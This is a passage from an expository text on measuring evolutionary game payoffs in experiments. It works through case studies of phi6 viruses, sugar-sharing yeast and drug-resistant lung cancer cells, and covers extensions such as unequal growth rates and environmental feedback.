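5. Calculate u = T − R and v = S − P, with their standard errors.

The lines should be straight if individuals meet in random pairs. The cultures with a single type give R and P directly. S and T always require some extrapolation because S, for example, is the growth rate of a cooperator in a population with no other cooperators. *Using spatial statistics to infer game-theoretic interactions in an agent-based model* also interprets the four numbers as growth rates among one's own type or the other type, and places each game on a map according to how well each type invades the other.

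Suppose the lines give R = 0.30, S = 0.24, T = 0.36 and P = 0.21 per hour, each with an independent standard error of 0.01. Then u = T − R = 0.06 and v = S − P = 0.03, both with a standard error of √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.032 to 0.088 for u and from 0.002 to 0.058 for v. Both intervals are above zero, though v's only barely, so this is a snowdrift game. The equilibrium fraction of cooperators, v/(u + v), is much less certain. It is one third, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

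A simpler version uses only the ratio of the two types. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the ratio of cooperators to defectors changes at a rate equal to the cooperators' growth rate minus the defectors'. If cooperators go from 10% to 20% of a culture in 24 hours, their advantage is about 0.034 per hour. A line fitted to this advantage as a function of x equals v at x = 0 and −u at x = 1. Anything that changes both growth rates equally, such as a slightly warmer spot in the incubator, cancels out. But the ratio does not measure R − P, so this version cannot distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a deadlock.

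### Uncertain signs and curved lines

If u is clearly positive but the error bar for v includes zero, the game could be snowdrift or the prisoner's dilemma (or deadlock), but not harmony or stag hunt. Reporting both possibilities is better than choosing the name that fits the best estimate. Even so, a v close to zero means that cooperators either disappear or persist as a small minority. With u = 0.06 and v no higher than 0.01, they would make up at most about 14% of the population.

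Extra replicates help most near the uncertain end of the line. For v, that means cultures with few cooperators. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many replicates, which may not be worth the effort if the difference is too small to matter in practice. For example, a type with an advantage of 0.002 per hour needs about three weeks to multiply its ratio to the other type by 2.7.

Curved lines are a bigger problem because the formula for x* no longer applies, and a straight line fitted to curved data can give the wrong sign at one end. The remedy is to fit a curve and find every point where the growth rates are equal. Wölfl and colleagues point out that the same kind of experiment can supply the data.

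Starting one set of cultures with, say, 1% cooperators and another with 1% defectors avoids having to choose a line or curve. If the rare type's share rises in both sets, u and v are both positive. If it falls in both, they are both negative. If only one type increases when rare, that type has the advantage whether it is rare or common. When the types coexist, the two sets should also approach the same mixture, which gives a direct measurement of the equilibrium.

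The rare type's starting share must be small enough. If cooperators can increase only while they are below 0.5% of the population, a culture that starts with 1% will suggest that they cannot invade. Repeating the test at 0.1% would show that they can. The rare type must also be numerous enough that chance doesn't determine whether it spreads, which is easy with a million cells but not with a hundred animals.

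### A prisoner's dilemma between viruses

Turner and Chao (1999) measured a complete payoff matrix for phi6, a virus that infects bacteria. When several viruses infect the same cell, they share the products that each makes inside it. A cooperator makes large amounts of these products, while a defector makes smaller amounts but captures a larger share.

The defectors came from an earlier evolution experiment described in *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus*. Three lineages of the virus evolved for 250 generations with five viruses per bacterium, and three others with 0.002. If viruses infect cells at random, about 97% of infected cells contain more than one virus at the higher ratio, and about 0.1% at the lower.

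Turner and Chao took a virus called φH2 from one of the crowded lineages and competed it against its ancestor at five starting shares between 10% and 90%, with four replicates of each. They again used five viruses per bacterium. One competitor carried a mutation that let it grow on a second species of bacteria, so they could count the two separately. They measured the fitness of φH2 as the factor by which its ratio to the ancestor changed during the test, corrected for the effect of the mutation.

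This fitness fell along a straight line from 1.99 when φH2 was very rare to 1.28 when it was very common. The first number is the ratio T/R and the second is P/S. Both are above 1, so T is greater than R and P is greater than S, which makes u positive and v negative. The 95% confidence band around the line stayed above 1 at every starting share. A second evolved virus, tested at seven shares, gave almost the same result.

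To get the full matrix, Turner and Chao set R to 1, which makes T equal to 1.99, and measured P in a separate experiment. They let the two viruses infect different bacteria before mixing them, so that φH2 shared cells only with its own kind. Its fitness relative to the ancestor, P, was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.05. Dividing 0.83 by 1.28 gives S = 0.65.

| | against the ancestor | against φH2 |
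|---|---|---|
| the ancestor gets | 1 | 0.65 |
| φH2 gets | 1.99 | 0.83 |

From this matrix, u = 0.99 and v = −0.18. The third difference, R − P, is 0.17, more than three times its standard error, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma rather than a deadlock. φH2 can take over even though a population of φH2 is less fit than the ancestral population it replaces. According to *Microbe Profile*, this is a trade-off in which viruses that evolved to exploit others became worse at exploiting the host cell.

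The exact numbers are less certain than the signs. The published slope of the line, −0.738, would put its far end at 1.25 instead of 1.28, which raises S only from 0.65 to 0.66. Fitting a straight line to the ratio of two fitnesses is also slightly inconsistent, because the ratio follows a slight curve if each virus's payoff changes linearly. When the viruses are equally common, the matrix predicts a relative fitness of 1.71, while the line gives 1.64.

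Treating the interaction as pairwise is also a simplification, because a cell contains five viruses on average. *Collective action in an RNA virus* fits the same data with a model that doesn't assume pairwise encounters. The takeover by φH2 is a prediction from short competitions at fixed starting shares. Turner and Chao did not follow a mixture long enough to see whether the ancestor disappeared.

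The signs apply only to crowded infections. Viruses from the uncrowded lineages did not evolve lower fitness. Turner and Chao attribute this to each virus reproducing mostly among its own copies, which has the same effect as clustering on a network. In *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6*, viruses that evolved under strictly clonal conditions had different payoffs, which changed the prediction to coexistence with their selfish counterparts.

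### Yeast that share sugar

Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) ran the well-mixed version of the yeast experiments. Producers make invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose, but each producer keeps only about 1% of these sugars.

The experimenters grew producers in competition with a strain that lacked the gene for invertase. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* reports that in most cases the two reached a stable mixture that did not depend on their starting shares. One might expect a prisoner's dilemma instead, because producers keep so little of their sugar.

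The explanation is that the first bit of sugar helps a cell much more than the same amount added later. Let x be the share of producers, and measure sugar in units of what each cell would have if everyone were a producer. If a producer keeps a fraction ε of its sugar and everyone shares the rest, the growth rates in Gore and his colleagues' model are

producer: [ε + (1 − ε)x]^α − c

non-producer: [(1 − ε)x]^α.

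Here c is the growth a cell loses by making the enzyme, and α describes how growth depends on sugar. If α were 1, growth would be proportional to sugar. With ε = 0.01, v would then be 0.01 − c and u would be c − 0.01. Because these have opposite signs, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma if c were above 0.01 and harmony if c were below it. Coexistence would be possible only if c were exactly 0.01.

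The measured value of α was about 0.15, and 0.01^0.15 is about 0.5, so a lone producer gets about half of the maximum benefit from the 1% of sugar that it keeps. A lone non-producer among producers gets almost the full benefit without the cost. This gives v = 0.50 − c and u = c − 0.0015, which have the signs of a snowdrift game for any cost c between 0.0015 and 0.50. The two strains coexist over this wide range of costs because the benefit is nonlinear.

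It also makes the measurement harder. If c is 0.02, the growth rates are equal when about 4% of cells are producers. The table compares this with what straight lines would give:

| Method | u | v | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the model exactly | 0.018 | 0.48 | Coexistence with 4% producers |
| Draw a straight line between the correct end values | 0.018 | 0.48 | Coexistence with 96% producers |
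| Fit a straight line to cultures with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% producers | 0.021 | −0.011 | Non-producers take over |

The last method misclassifies the game even with perfect measurements, because the advantage of producing is negative in all five cultures and rises steeply only when producers are much rarer than in these cultures. A competition that starts with 1% producers would give the correct sign.

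### Changing the yeast game with nutrients

Gore and his colleagues changed the signs by changing what they fed the yeast. Their producers could not make histidine, an amino acid, and had to take it up from the medium, while the non-producers made their own. Reducing the histidine supply slowed the producers' growth, which increased the disadvantage of cooperating. Adding glucose helped both strains but made the producers' own sugar less valuable. Either change could turn the snowdrift game into a prisoner's dilemma, driving the producers to extinction.

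Adding the same amount to both strains' sugar shows the effect of glucose in the model. If the medium supplies a tenth of what a population of producers would release, the 1% that a lone producer keeps raises its sugar only from 0.10 to 0.11, which increases its growth by about 0.01. With a cost of 0.02, v falls from 0.48 to −0.01 and the producers disappear, while u stays positive.

Wang and Goldenfeld (2010), in *Theory of cooperation in a micro-organismal snowdrift game*, tried to predict where the boundary lies. In their model, both strains grow on shared glucose, but the cost of producing reduces the producers' growth on it to a fraction γ. Producers also gain an amount ζ per hour from the sugar they keep. If the medium contains g percent glucose, a few producers can spread among non-producers when

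ζ > (1 − γ) × 0.44 × g^0.15.

The left side is what a rare producer gains from its own sugar, and the right side is what it loses on the shared glucose. Wang and Goldenfeld estimated γ and ζ for four histidine levels. Solving the condition for g gives the highest glucose concentration at which producers can invade:

| Histidine (micrograms per millilitre) | γ | ζ (per hour) | Producers can invade below |
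|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.269 | 0.15% glucose |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.260 | 0.08% |
| 1 | 0.061 | 0.241 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 0.027 | 0.222 | 0.013% |

The model predicts that with plenty of histidine, the game remains a snowdrift game across the experimental range of glucose concentrations, which ended at 0.03%. With very little histidine, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma within that range, but the threshold is uncertain because changing ζ by one standard deviation moves it to 0.007% or 0.022% glucose. The equilibrium can also change while the signs stay the same. At the highest histidine level, raising glucose from 0.001% to 0.03% reduces the predicted equilibrium share of producers from a little over 20% to about 6%.

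Wang and Goldenfeld estimated γ and ζ using data from the observed mixtures, and their predictions agree well with those same mixtures. This agreement supports the idea that a few constants can describe many nutrient conditions, but it doesn't show that one could predict the game for a new strain without first growing it in competition.

A model based on the yeast genome comes closer to that. Zomorrodi and Segrè (2017), in *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies*, used a reconstruction of the cell's entire network of chemical reactions. For each pair of strains, they calculated the fastest growth that the network allowed and entered it in the payoff matrix. They varied the energy cost of splitting sucrose and the fraction of sugar that producers kept, and found three types of game:

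- The game was a prisoner's dilemma when the cost was high or producers kept little sugar.
- It was what they call a mutually beneficial game, in which producers take over, when the cost was low and producers kept a lot. This corresponds to harmony.
- It was a snowdrift game in between.

Adding glucose turned all of the snowdrift region and part of the harmony region into a prisoner's dilemma. The curvature was not an assumption of the model, so there was no need to choose a value of α. In simulations of *Escherichia coli* that leaked one of twenty amino acids, the main outcomes were again the prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift and harmony games, and not the stag hunt.

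### Producers, group growth and wild yeast

A population's growth can peak at a mixture of producers and non-producers, even though non-producers look like cheats. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) first measured the costs and benefits separately in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*. Without sucrose, where invertase is useless, non-producers had a 4% fitness advantage. When each strain grew alone on sucrose, producers grew at 0.56 doublings per hour and non-producers at 0.46. Producing is therefore costly, but a population of producers grows faster than one of non-producers, so R is greater than P.

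The researchers then grew mixtures of the two strains until the sugar ran out. The final number of cells was highest when both strains were present. The basic snowdrift model doesn't predict this, because S + T equals 2R there and the average payoff is highest when everyone cooperates. In a matrix game, a mixture can do better than full cooperation only if S + T exceeds 2R.

MacLean and colleagues trace the difference to two features of yeast. Cells use glucose less efficiently when it is abundant, so a population of producers wastes some of its sugar. Producers also adjust their enzyme production to the glucose around them rather than to the remaining sucrose, so they can make more enzyme than the population needs. Having some non-producers in the population reduces both kinds of waste.

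In MacLean and colleagues' competitions, the relative fitness of producers fell as producers became more common. The researchers fitted a curve to these data instead of a straight line, and estimated that the strains would have equal fitness at about 38% producers in better-mixed cultures and 46% in poorly mixed ones. These results again have the signs of a snowdrift game. The signs don't determine which mixture grows most, and in MacLean and colleagues' model the stable mixture has a different share of producers from the most productive one. In The Scientist's *Cheating yeast help group*, Gore similarly cautioned that one still has to ask how the population will evolve.

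These experiments show that the two strains can coexist in a laboratory, but not that they do so in nature. In *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, Bozdag and Greig (2014) tested 110 wild strains and found that all of them produced invertase. Eighty were *Saccharomyces paradoxus*, a wild relative of brewer's yeast, from oak and maple trees. The other thirty were *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, the species used in the laboratory experiments, from apparently natural sources such as forests, soil and nectar.

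If the strains were independent samples from one population, this result would make a share of non-producers above about 3% unlikely. The strains came from several continents and habitats, so this figure is only a rough guide. But if non-producers persist by exploiting producers, the two should occur in the same habitat, and Bozdag and Greig found no habitat with both. They argue that strains have adapted to the amount of sucrose around them. The only three strains with extra invertase genes came from sucrose-rich nectar, and several of the non-producers in an earlier survey came from places with little sucrose, such as olive processing.

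The wild strains also made so much more invertase than the laboratory producer that Bozdag and Greig had to dilute them to measure it. Costs and benefits in the wild may therefore differ from those in the experiments, so we can't infer from a snowdrift game between two laboratory strains which game, if any, yeast cells play on an oak tree.

### Drug resistance in lung cancer cells

Kaznatcheev, Peacock and colleagues (2019) applied the full procedure to two types of cells from a non-small cell lung cancer, one sensitive to the drug alectinib and one resistant to it. They grew the cells with and without the drug, and with and without fibroblasts, cells of the connective tissue that often surrounds a tumour.

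In the experiment described in *Which evolutionary game-theoretic model best captures NSCLC dynamics?* (Garjani, Dubbeldam and colleagues, 2026), cultures started with 0, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 90 or 100% sensitive cells. Each starting share had six replicates in each of the four environments, for a total of 192 cultures. Sensitive cells glowed green and resistant cells red, and measuring both colours every four hours for five days gave the size of each population. The cultures with alectinib received a single dose after 20 hours.

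The sensitive cells can take the cooperators' row, although nothing in the experiment depends on their being cooperative. Then u is the advantage of a rare resistant cell among sensitive ones, and v is the advantage of a rare sensitive cell among resistant ones. The measured growth rates led to these predictions:

| Environment | Sign of u | Sign of v | Game | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
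| No drug, no fibroblasts | + | − | Deadlock | Resistant cells take over |
| Fibroblasts only | + | + | Leader | Both types coexist |
| Alectinib only | + | − | Deadlock | Resistant cells take over |
| Alectinib and fibroblasts | + | − | Deadlock | Resistant cells take over |

The same two types of cell play different games in different surroundings. Without the drug, adding fibroblasts changes only the sign of v, which changes the prediction from the loss of sensitive cells to coexistence. Adding alectinib reverses the sign again. In the Leader game, each type grows faster among the other type than among its own.

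In the first row, resistant cells had the advantage even without the drug. This is surprising because cancer researchers often assume that resistance makes cells less fit when the drug is absent, so that sensitive cells will outgrow resistant ones when treatment stops. The resistant cells also tended to grow faster, which is why the game is a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. According to these signs, stopping alectinib would allow a few remaining sensitive cells to increase only if fibroblasts were present.

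The prediction for cells grown without drug or fibroblasts is also the least certain. Garjani and colleagues fitted a model of population growth to the same data and found coexistence there too, with few sensitive cells. Resistant cells can invade in both analyses, but sensitive cells can invade only in the one by Garjani and colleagues. Longer competitions that start with very few sensitive cells would directly test whether they can invade.

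Kaznatcheev and his colleagues measured growth at different mixtures of the two cell types and used the replicator equation to predict the end states. The experiment lasted five days, which is too short to confirm those predictions. The measured growth rates reflect everything in the dish, including any tendency of neighbouring cells to be of the same type. Correcting the resulting matrix with the formulas for networks would therefore count this clustering twice.

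Other researchers have since used the method to compare treatments. For *A novel combination therapy for ER+ breast cancer suppresses drug resistance*, Emond, West and colleagues (2026) screened 37 drugs on breast cancer cells that had become resistant to chemotherapy. They then grew sensitive and resistant cells together in three-dimensional clusters, varying the starting share of each type. Disulfiram put resistant cells at a disadvantage, especially when they competed with sensitive cells. Such a drug lowers u and raises v. Testing each type alone would have missed the part of this effect that comes from competition.

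Whether a game measured in a dish also describes a tumour is still an open question. Marusyk (2026), a co-author of the lung cancer study, asks in lecture slides for *ISDG Plenary 2026* whether such games are stable and whether one can analyse them at all when other cell populations are present. *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer* reports a test in mice that found no benefit of adaptive treatment with alectinib over standard treatment. That result is compatible with the deadlock measured under the drug, but it cannot confirm the matrix, because many more factors influence growth in a whole tumour than in the four environments tested in the dish.

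## Checking for growth differences, changing payoffs and further strategies

Even accurately measured signs can give the wrong prediction if one of the remaining baseline assumptions fails. Types may grow at different rates for reasons unrelated to the game. A population may change its surroundings in ways that alter the payoffs. Individuals may have more than two strategies, including ones that depend on what happened before.

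### Unequal growth rates

The replicator equation assumes that all types would grow equally fast without the game. To find out what happens when they don't, Tarnita and Traulsen start from the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for interacting species. These equations follow numbers of individuals instead of shares. Let there be n₁ cooperators and n₂ defectors, and let r₁ and r₂ be their intrinsic growth rates, meaning how fast each type grows when it is rare and the game has no effect. Each cooperator present changes the growth rate of cooperators by R and that of defectors by T, and each defector changes them by S and P:

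dn₁/dt = n₁(r₁ + Rn₁ + Sn₂)

dn₂/dt = n₂(r₂ + Tn₁ + Pn₂).

R and P are negative here because individuals of the same type compete for food and space. ST must also be less than RP to keep the mixed population from growing without limit.

The logarithm of the ratio n₁/n₂ changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two brackets. Writing n for the total n₁ + n₂ and x for the share of cooperators, this difference is r₁ − r₂ + n[(1 − x)v − xu], so

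dx/dt = nx(1 − x)[(r₁ − r₂)/n + (1 − x)v − xu].

The factor n at the front affects only the speed. The only other difference from the replicator equation is the term (r₁ − r₂)/n, which is zero if the intrinsic growth rates are equal and becomes negligible if the population grows without limit. Otherwise, predicting the shares also requires following the size of the population.

The extra term shifts the boundaries between the four types of game. If both intrinsic rates are positive, defectors on their own stop growing when n₂ = −r₂/P. A rare cooperator then grows at the rate r₁ − r₂S/P, which is positive if

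S − P(r₁/r₂) > 0.

By the same reasoning, a rare defector can invade a population of cooperators if

T − R(r₂/r₁) > 0.

These two expressions replace v and u, and equal them when r₁ = r₂. If cooperators have the higher intrinsic rate, they can invade at a lower S than before, and defectors need a higher T to invade.

Tarnita and Traulsen illustrate this with R = −3, S = −5, T = 1 and P = −4. These payoffs have the order of a prisoner's dilemma, with u = 4 and v = −1. If both intrinsic growth rates are 1, defectors alone reach a density of 1/4. A rare cooperator then grows at 1 − 5/4 = −1/4, so cooperators disappear. If r₁ is 1.5 instead, a rare cooperator grows at 1/4 and can invade. Defectors can still invade cooperators, so the two types coexist. Both growth rates are zero at n₁ = 1/17 and n₂ = 9/34, where about 18% of the population are cooperators. With r₁ = 2, the share is 37.5%.

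Cooperators in this example need an intrinsic advantage of more than 25% to survive, but no advantage would let them eliminate the defectors, because defectors benefit from every cooperator they meet. If cooperators also slow the defectors' growth, a large enough advantage does let them take over. With T = −2, for example, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma at equal growth rates. If r₂ is 1, the two types coexist when r₁ is between 1.25 and 1.5, and cooperators take over when r₁ is above 1.5.

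Negative intrinsic rates restrict the outcomes further. If r₁ is positive and r₂ is negative, defectors cannot survive alone, so either the two types coexist or cooperators take over. If both rates are negative, both types die out.

When two species have equal intrinsic growth rates, a mutualism between them has the signs of a snowdrift game. Each species helps the other, so S and T are positive, and since R and P are negative, u and v are both positive. Biologists sometimes treat mutualism as the counterpart of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but that game has different signs.

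### What measured payoffs already include

Tarnita and Traulsen apply their argument to the yeast that shares sugar, treating the advantage that rare producers get from keeping 1% of their sugar as a difference in intrinsic growth rates. In their view, coexistence surprised researchers only because the researchers had labelled the enzyme a costly public good and applied a theory that assumes equal growth rates. Someone who started from the Lotka-Volterra equations would have expected either coexistence or the loss of the producers, depending on the size of the advantage.

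This criticism applies to games that researchers infer from a description of costs and benefits. It is weaker when they measure the payoffs as total growth rates, because these already include intrinsic differences. Garjani and colleagues make this point about 2×2 matrices in general, and add that the four payoffs also include the effects of crowding. The yeast model of Gore and colleagues likewise counts the 1% as part of a producer's payoff. Researchers can then attribute this advantage to either the game or the producer's intrinsic growth, and the choice is only one of labelling.

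But total growth rates can change with density. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, a type's growth rate consists of its intrinsic rate plus n times its average payoff. An experimenter who measures total growth rates at density n therefore finds nu − (r₁ − r₂) in place of u and nv + (r₁ − r₂) in place of v. For Tarnita and Traulsen's example with r₁ = 1.5 and r₂ = 1, this gives:

| Density n | Measured u | Measured v | Signs of | Predicted outcome |
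|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.40 | Harmony | Cooperators take over |
| 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.18 | Snowdrift | 18% cooperators |
| 0.60 | 1.90 | −0.10 | Prisoner's dilemma | Defectors take over |

Only the middle row gives the correct outcome, because 0.32 is the density at which the mixed population stops growing. Measurements from sparse cultures, where cells still have plenty of food, would lead us to predict that cooperators take over. A measured matrix is therefore reliable only for populations of similar density. Repeating the measurement at two or three densities would show whether the signs change. If the types affect each other only through their shares, not through density, the signs stay the same and the replicator equation works with total growth rates.

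Tarnita and Traulsen recommend Lotka-Volterra equations or other more ecological models for biological systems in which intrinsic rates may differ. They make an exception for cases, such as human social behaviour, where the replicator equation fits at least as well.

### Growth alone and growth in company

Barker-Clarke and colleagues ask how far one can predict competition between two types from growing each by itself. With the wild type in the cooperator's row and a mutant in the defector's row, separate cultures measure only R and P. The other two payoffs show how each type's growth changes in the company of the other. One can therefore write the two differences as

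u = (P − R) + (T − P)

v = (S − R) − (P − R).

P − R is the mutant's advantage when each type grows alone. T − P is what a mutant gains from being among the wild type, and S − R is what a wild-type individual gains from being among mutants. Barker-Clarke and colleagues call P − R intrinsic because it compares growth in pure cultures. That growth includes a type's effects on itself, whereas Tarnita and Traulsen's intrinsic rate excludes all interactions.

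Barker-Clarke and colleagues name four ways in which the two parts can combine. The payoffs below follow from their formulas, with an advantage of 20%:

| Name | Wild type (R, S) | Mutant (T, P) | Mutant's growth alone | Mutant's growth in any mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 1, 1 | 1.2, 1.2 | 20% faster | 20% faster |
| Masking | 1, 1.2 | 1, 1.2 | 20% faster | Equal |
| Mirroring | 1, 1.5 | 0.8, 1.2 | 20% faster | 20% slower |
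| Mimicry | 1, 0.83 | 1.2, 1 | Equal | 20% faster |

The mirroring example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the mutants are the cooperators. They grow faster alone than the wild type does, but lose every competition with it. Similarly, the ancestral phi6 virus did better on its own, but the evolved virus won in mixtures. But if T − P and S − R are both smaller in absolute value than P − R, u and v must have opposite signs, and the type that grows faster alone also wins in mixtures.

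Barker-Clarke and colleagues calculated the two parts for 29 matrices from eight papers, mostly on bacteria and cancer cells. Differences in growth alone dominated in some matrices and interactions in others. In the bacteria, neither interaction was more than twice as large as the difference in growth alone. The two most extreme cases, with ratios above five, came from cancer models. The matrix closest to mirroring came from lung cancer cells, and those closest to masking and maintenance came from two environments in the alectinib experiment.

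These cases show that separate cultures can mislead, but not how often they do. Ten of the 29 matrices come from a single study of tumours in mice, and that study's method fixes one payoff at zero. Barker-Clarke and colleagues say this is why those matrices look like mirroring. They also expect that researchers are more likely to publish experiments that reveal interactions.

### The lung cancer data with population sizes

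Garjani and colleagues used the alectinib experiment to estimate growth, crowding and competition separately. The original analysis followed only the shares of sensitive and resistant cells, whereas they fitted their models to the numbers of both. Without the drug, sensitive cells in their preferred model grow at the rate

ρ[1 − (sensitive cells + α × resistant cells)/K].

Here ρ is the intrinsic growth rate and K is the carrying capacity, the number of sensitive cells at which growth stops in a pure culture. The competition coefficient α measures how much one resistant cell slows the growth of sensitive cells, compared with one more sensitive cell. Resistant cells have a corresponding formula with their own ρ, K and α.

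They estimated ρ and K from pure cultures and kept both fixed while estimating the competition coefficients from mixtures. They did this because estimating everything at once led to overfitting, in which a model has so many adjustable numbers that it fits chance variation. They also compared fifteen versions of three growth models. The versions with at least three adjustable numbers fitted almost equally well, so they could not tell from the data alone which growth curve was right. They chose the logistic model above, partly because it extends easily to competition between two types.

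In this model, a few sensitive cells can invade a resistant population if α is less than the sensitive cells' K divided by the resistant cells' K. The intrinsic growth rates do not appear in this condition. This is compatible with Tarnita and Traulsen's result because they kept the payoffs fixed, so a higher r₁ also raised the density cooperators could reach alone. Garjani and colleagues treat that density, K, as a separate quantity.

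Without the drug, the typical competition coefficients were 0.52 for the effect of resistant cells on sensitive ones and 0.58 for the reverse. Both are below 1, so cells compete less with the other type than with their own, which favours coexistence. The predicted outcomes match the original analysis, including coexistence with fibroblasts alone, except that a few sensitive cells survive in the untreated control.

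The new prediction for the control is also uncertain. It uses median estimates, and fibroblasts had no statistically significant effect on either competition coefficient. The contrast between a few surviving sensitive cells in the control and a more even mixture with fibroblasts depends on a difference between medians that could be due to chance. Starting cultures with different total numbers of cells, as well as different shares of each type, would help measure the coefficients more precisely.

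The two analyses also differ on why resistant cells do well without the drug. Garjani and colleagues attribute the cells' advantage to a larger carrying capacity rather than faster growth. This could matter for treatment, because limiting how many cells a tumour can support is different from slowing cell division.

### When behaviour changes the payoffs

The payoffs themselves can change if behaviour affects the environment. Herders who overgraze a shared pasture reduce what everyone can get from it later, which may also change whether it pays to overgraze. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, combined the replicator equation with an equation for the state of the environment, z, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (rich):

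dz/dt = z(1 − z)[θx − (1 − x)].

Cooperators restore the environment, defectors degrade it, and θ is the ratio of the first rate to the second. The payoffs change gradually from one matrix at z = 0 to another at z = 1, so u and v do too. The subscripts 0 and 1 below refer to these matrices.

If the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the environment is rich and has the signs of harmony when it is depleted, the population can cycle between cooperation and defection. *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (2019) describes how this happens. In a rich environment the population switches from cooperation to defection, which degrades the environment. Cooperators then return and restore it, and defectors invade again.

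Whether the cycle lasts depends on the payoffs at both extremes. It does if

(R₀ − T₀)(P₁ − S₁) > (S₀ − P₀)(T₁ − R₁).

The left side multiplies the advantages each strategy has when common, which are those of cooperation among cooperators in the depleted environment and defection among defectors in the rich one. The right side multiplies the advantages each has when rare. The condition can also be interpreted through the signs of u and v. As the environment improves, u changes from negative to positive and v from positive to negative. If v changes first, both are negative for a while, so the game passes through a stag hunt, whose mixed equilibrium is unstable. If u changes first, the game passes through a snowdrift game, and the population settles at a stable mixture.

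For example, suppose the rich environment has a prisoner's dilemma with payoff rows (3, 0) and (5, 1), and the depleted one has a harmony game with rows (2, 1) and (1, 0). The left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so there are no lasting cycles. If cooperators restore the environment twice as fast as defectors degrade it, the population settles at one third cooperators, with z at about 0.43. The share of cooperators at this point depends only on θ, because the environment stays constant only if restoration and degradation balance. If T₀ falls from 1 to −1, so that exploiting a cooperator in a depleted environment gives a negative payoff, the left side rises to 3 and the population cycles.

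The swings grow over time. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) describes the result as a heteroclinic cycle, a path that connects the four extreme combinations of strategy and environment. Each round, the population comes closer to each extreme and stays near it longer. In a finite population, one strategy might therefore die out by chance during a swing.

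In Georgia Tech's *Game Theory Shows How Tragedies of the Commons Might be Averted*, Weitz concludes that a small group of cooperators can eventually improve conditions for everyone. In the model, this happens only if v is positive in the depleted environment. If defection has the higher payoff there too, cooperators disappear and the environment stays depleted.

The relative speed of behavioural and environmental change doesn't affect whether cycles occur in this model. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* finds that it does matter when the environment also changes by itself, for instance when a resource regrows, and that such an environment can damp the cycles. In an example from the same paper that fits Weitz and colleagues' version better, fish switch between activity and hiding depending on how their predators feed. If all fish respond at the same threshold, the environment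 as a whole moves towards one of two extremes.

The game can be any of the four types when the environment is depleted and any of the four when it is rich, which gives sixteen combinations. Ito and Yamamichi (2024) aim to cover all possibilities in *A complete classification of evolutionary games with environmental feedback*. Adding a regulator leads to further outcomes. In *Tripartite System Dynamics of Cooperation Ecological Resources and Adaptive Regulation*, Liu, Li and Hua (2026) model regulation that tightens automatically when the population misses social or environmental targets. This can produce bistability or lasting cycles, which they offer as an explanation for environmental policies that alternate between crackdowns and relapses.

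### Environments that respond immediately

If the environment responds immediately, the population cannot cycle, because its state is again a single number, x. Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, study such a model, in which the quality of the environment equals the current share of cooperators. The usual matrix applies when everyone cooperates. When everyone defects, the two rows trade places, so cooperators get the payoffs that defectors would normally get. At mixtures in between, the payoffs are a weighted average of the two matrices, and the replicator equation becomes

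dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)[(1 − x)v − xu].

The new factor, 2x − 1, is negative when cooperators are a minority. It therefore reverses the direction of evolution below one half and leaves it unchanged above. For the four example games, this gives:

| Game | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | No cooperators | 50% cooperators |
| Snowdrift | 33% cooperators | None if they start below 33%, otherwise 50% |
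| Stag hunt | None if they start below 75%, otherwise 100% | 50% if they start below 75%, otherwise 100% |
| Harmony | 100% cooperators | None if they start below 50%, otherwise 100% |

Feedback keeps cooperation from dying out in the prisoner's dilemma but can eliminate it in the harmony game. To avoid extra parameters, Chen and colleagues assumed that the rows swap completely. The value of one half follows from that assumption and isn't an estimate for any real environment.

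They report that simulations on a square lattice agree with their predictions, but the agreement is loose. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma settled at about 35% instead of the predicted 50%. In a harmony game, cooperators took over from every starting share above 10%, although the equation predicts this only for starting shares above half.

### Pairs that change their game

The payoffs can also change separately for each pair of individuals. Su, McAvoy and colleagues showed in *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2019) that such changes can make cooperation much easier to establish. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) that the effect depends on the game. In the version they study most closely, a pair moves to a game in which cooperating produces a benefit b₁ if both cooperate, and otherwise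 to a game with a lower benefit b₂.

Since strategies change only rarely, two cooperators nearly always play the better game and all other pairs the worse one. The process therefore works like a single fixed game:

| | R | S | T | P | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | b₁ − c | −c | b₂ | 0 | c − (b₁ − b₂) | −c |
| Snowdrift | b₁ − c/2 | b₂ − c | b₂ | 0 | c/2 − (b₁ − b₂) | b₂ − c |

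In the donation game, a lone cooperator loses c and receives nothing, so a worse game lowers only the defector's payoff. If b₁ exceeds b₂ by more than c, u becomes negative and the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt. In the snowdrift game, the lone cooperator also gets a lower payoff, because it benefits from its own work.

Under the one-third law, selection favours a single cooperator in a large, well-mixed population when 2v > u. In the donation game, this condition becomes b₁ − b₂ > 3c. In the snowdrift game, it becomes b₁ > 5c/4 + (b₁ − b₂)/2, so a larger difference between the games raises the threshold. Zhang and colleagues obtain the same two results from their general formula for networks.

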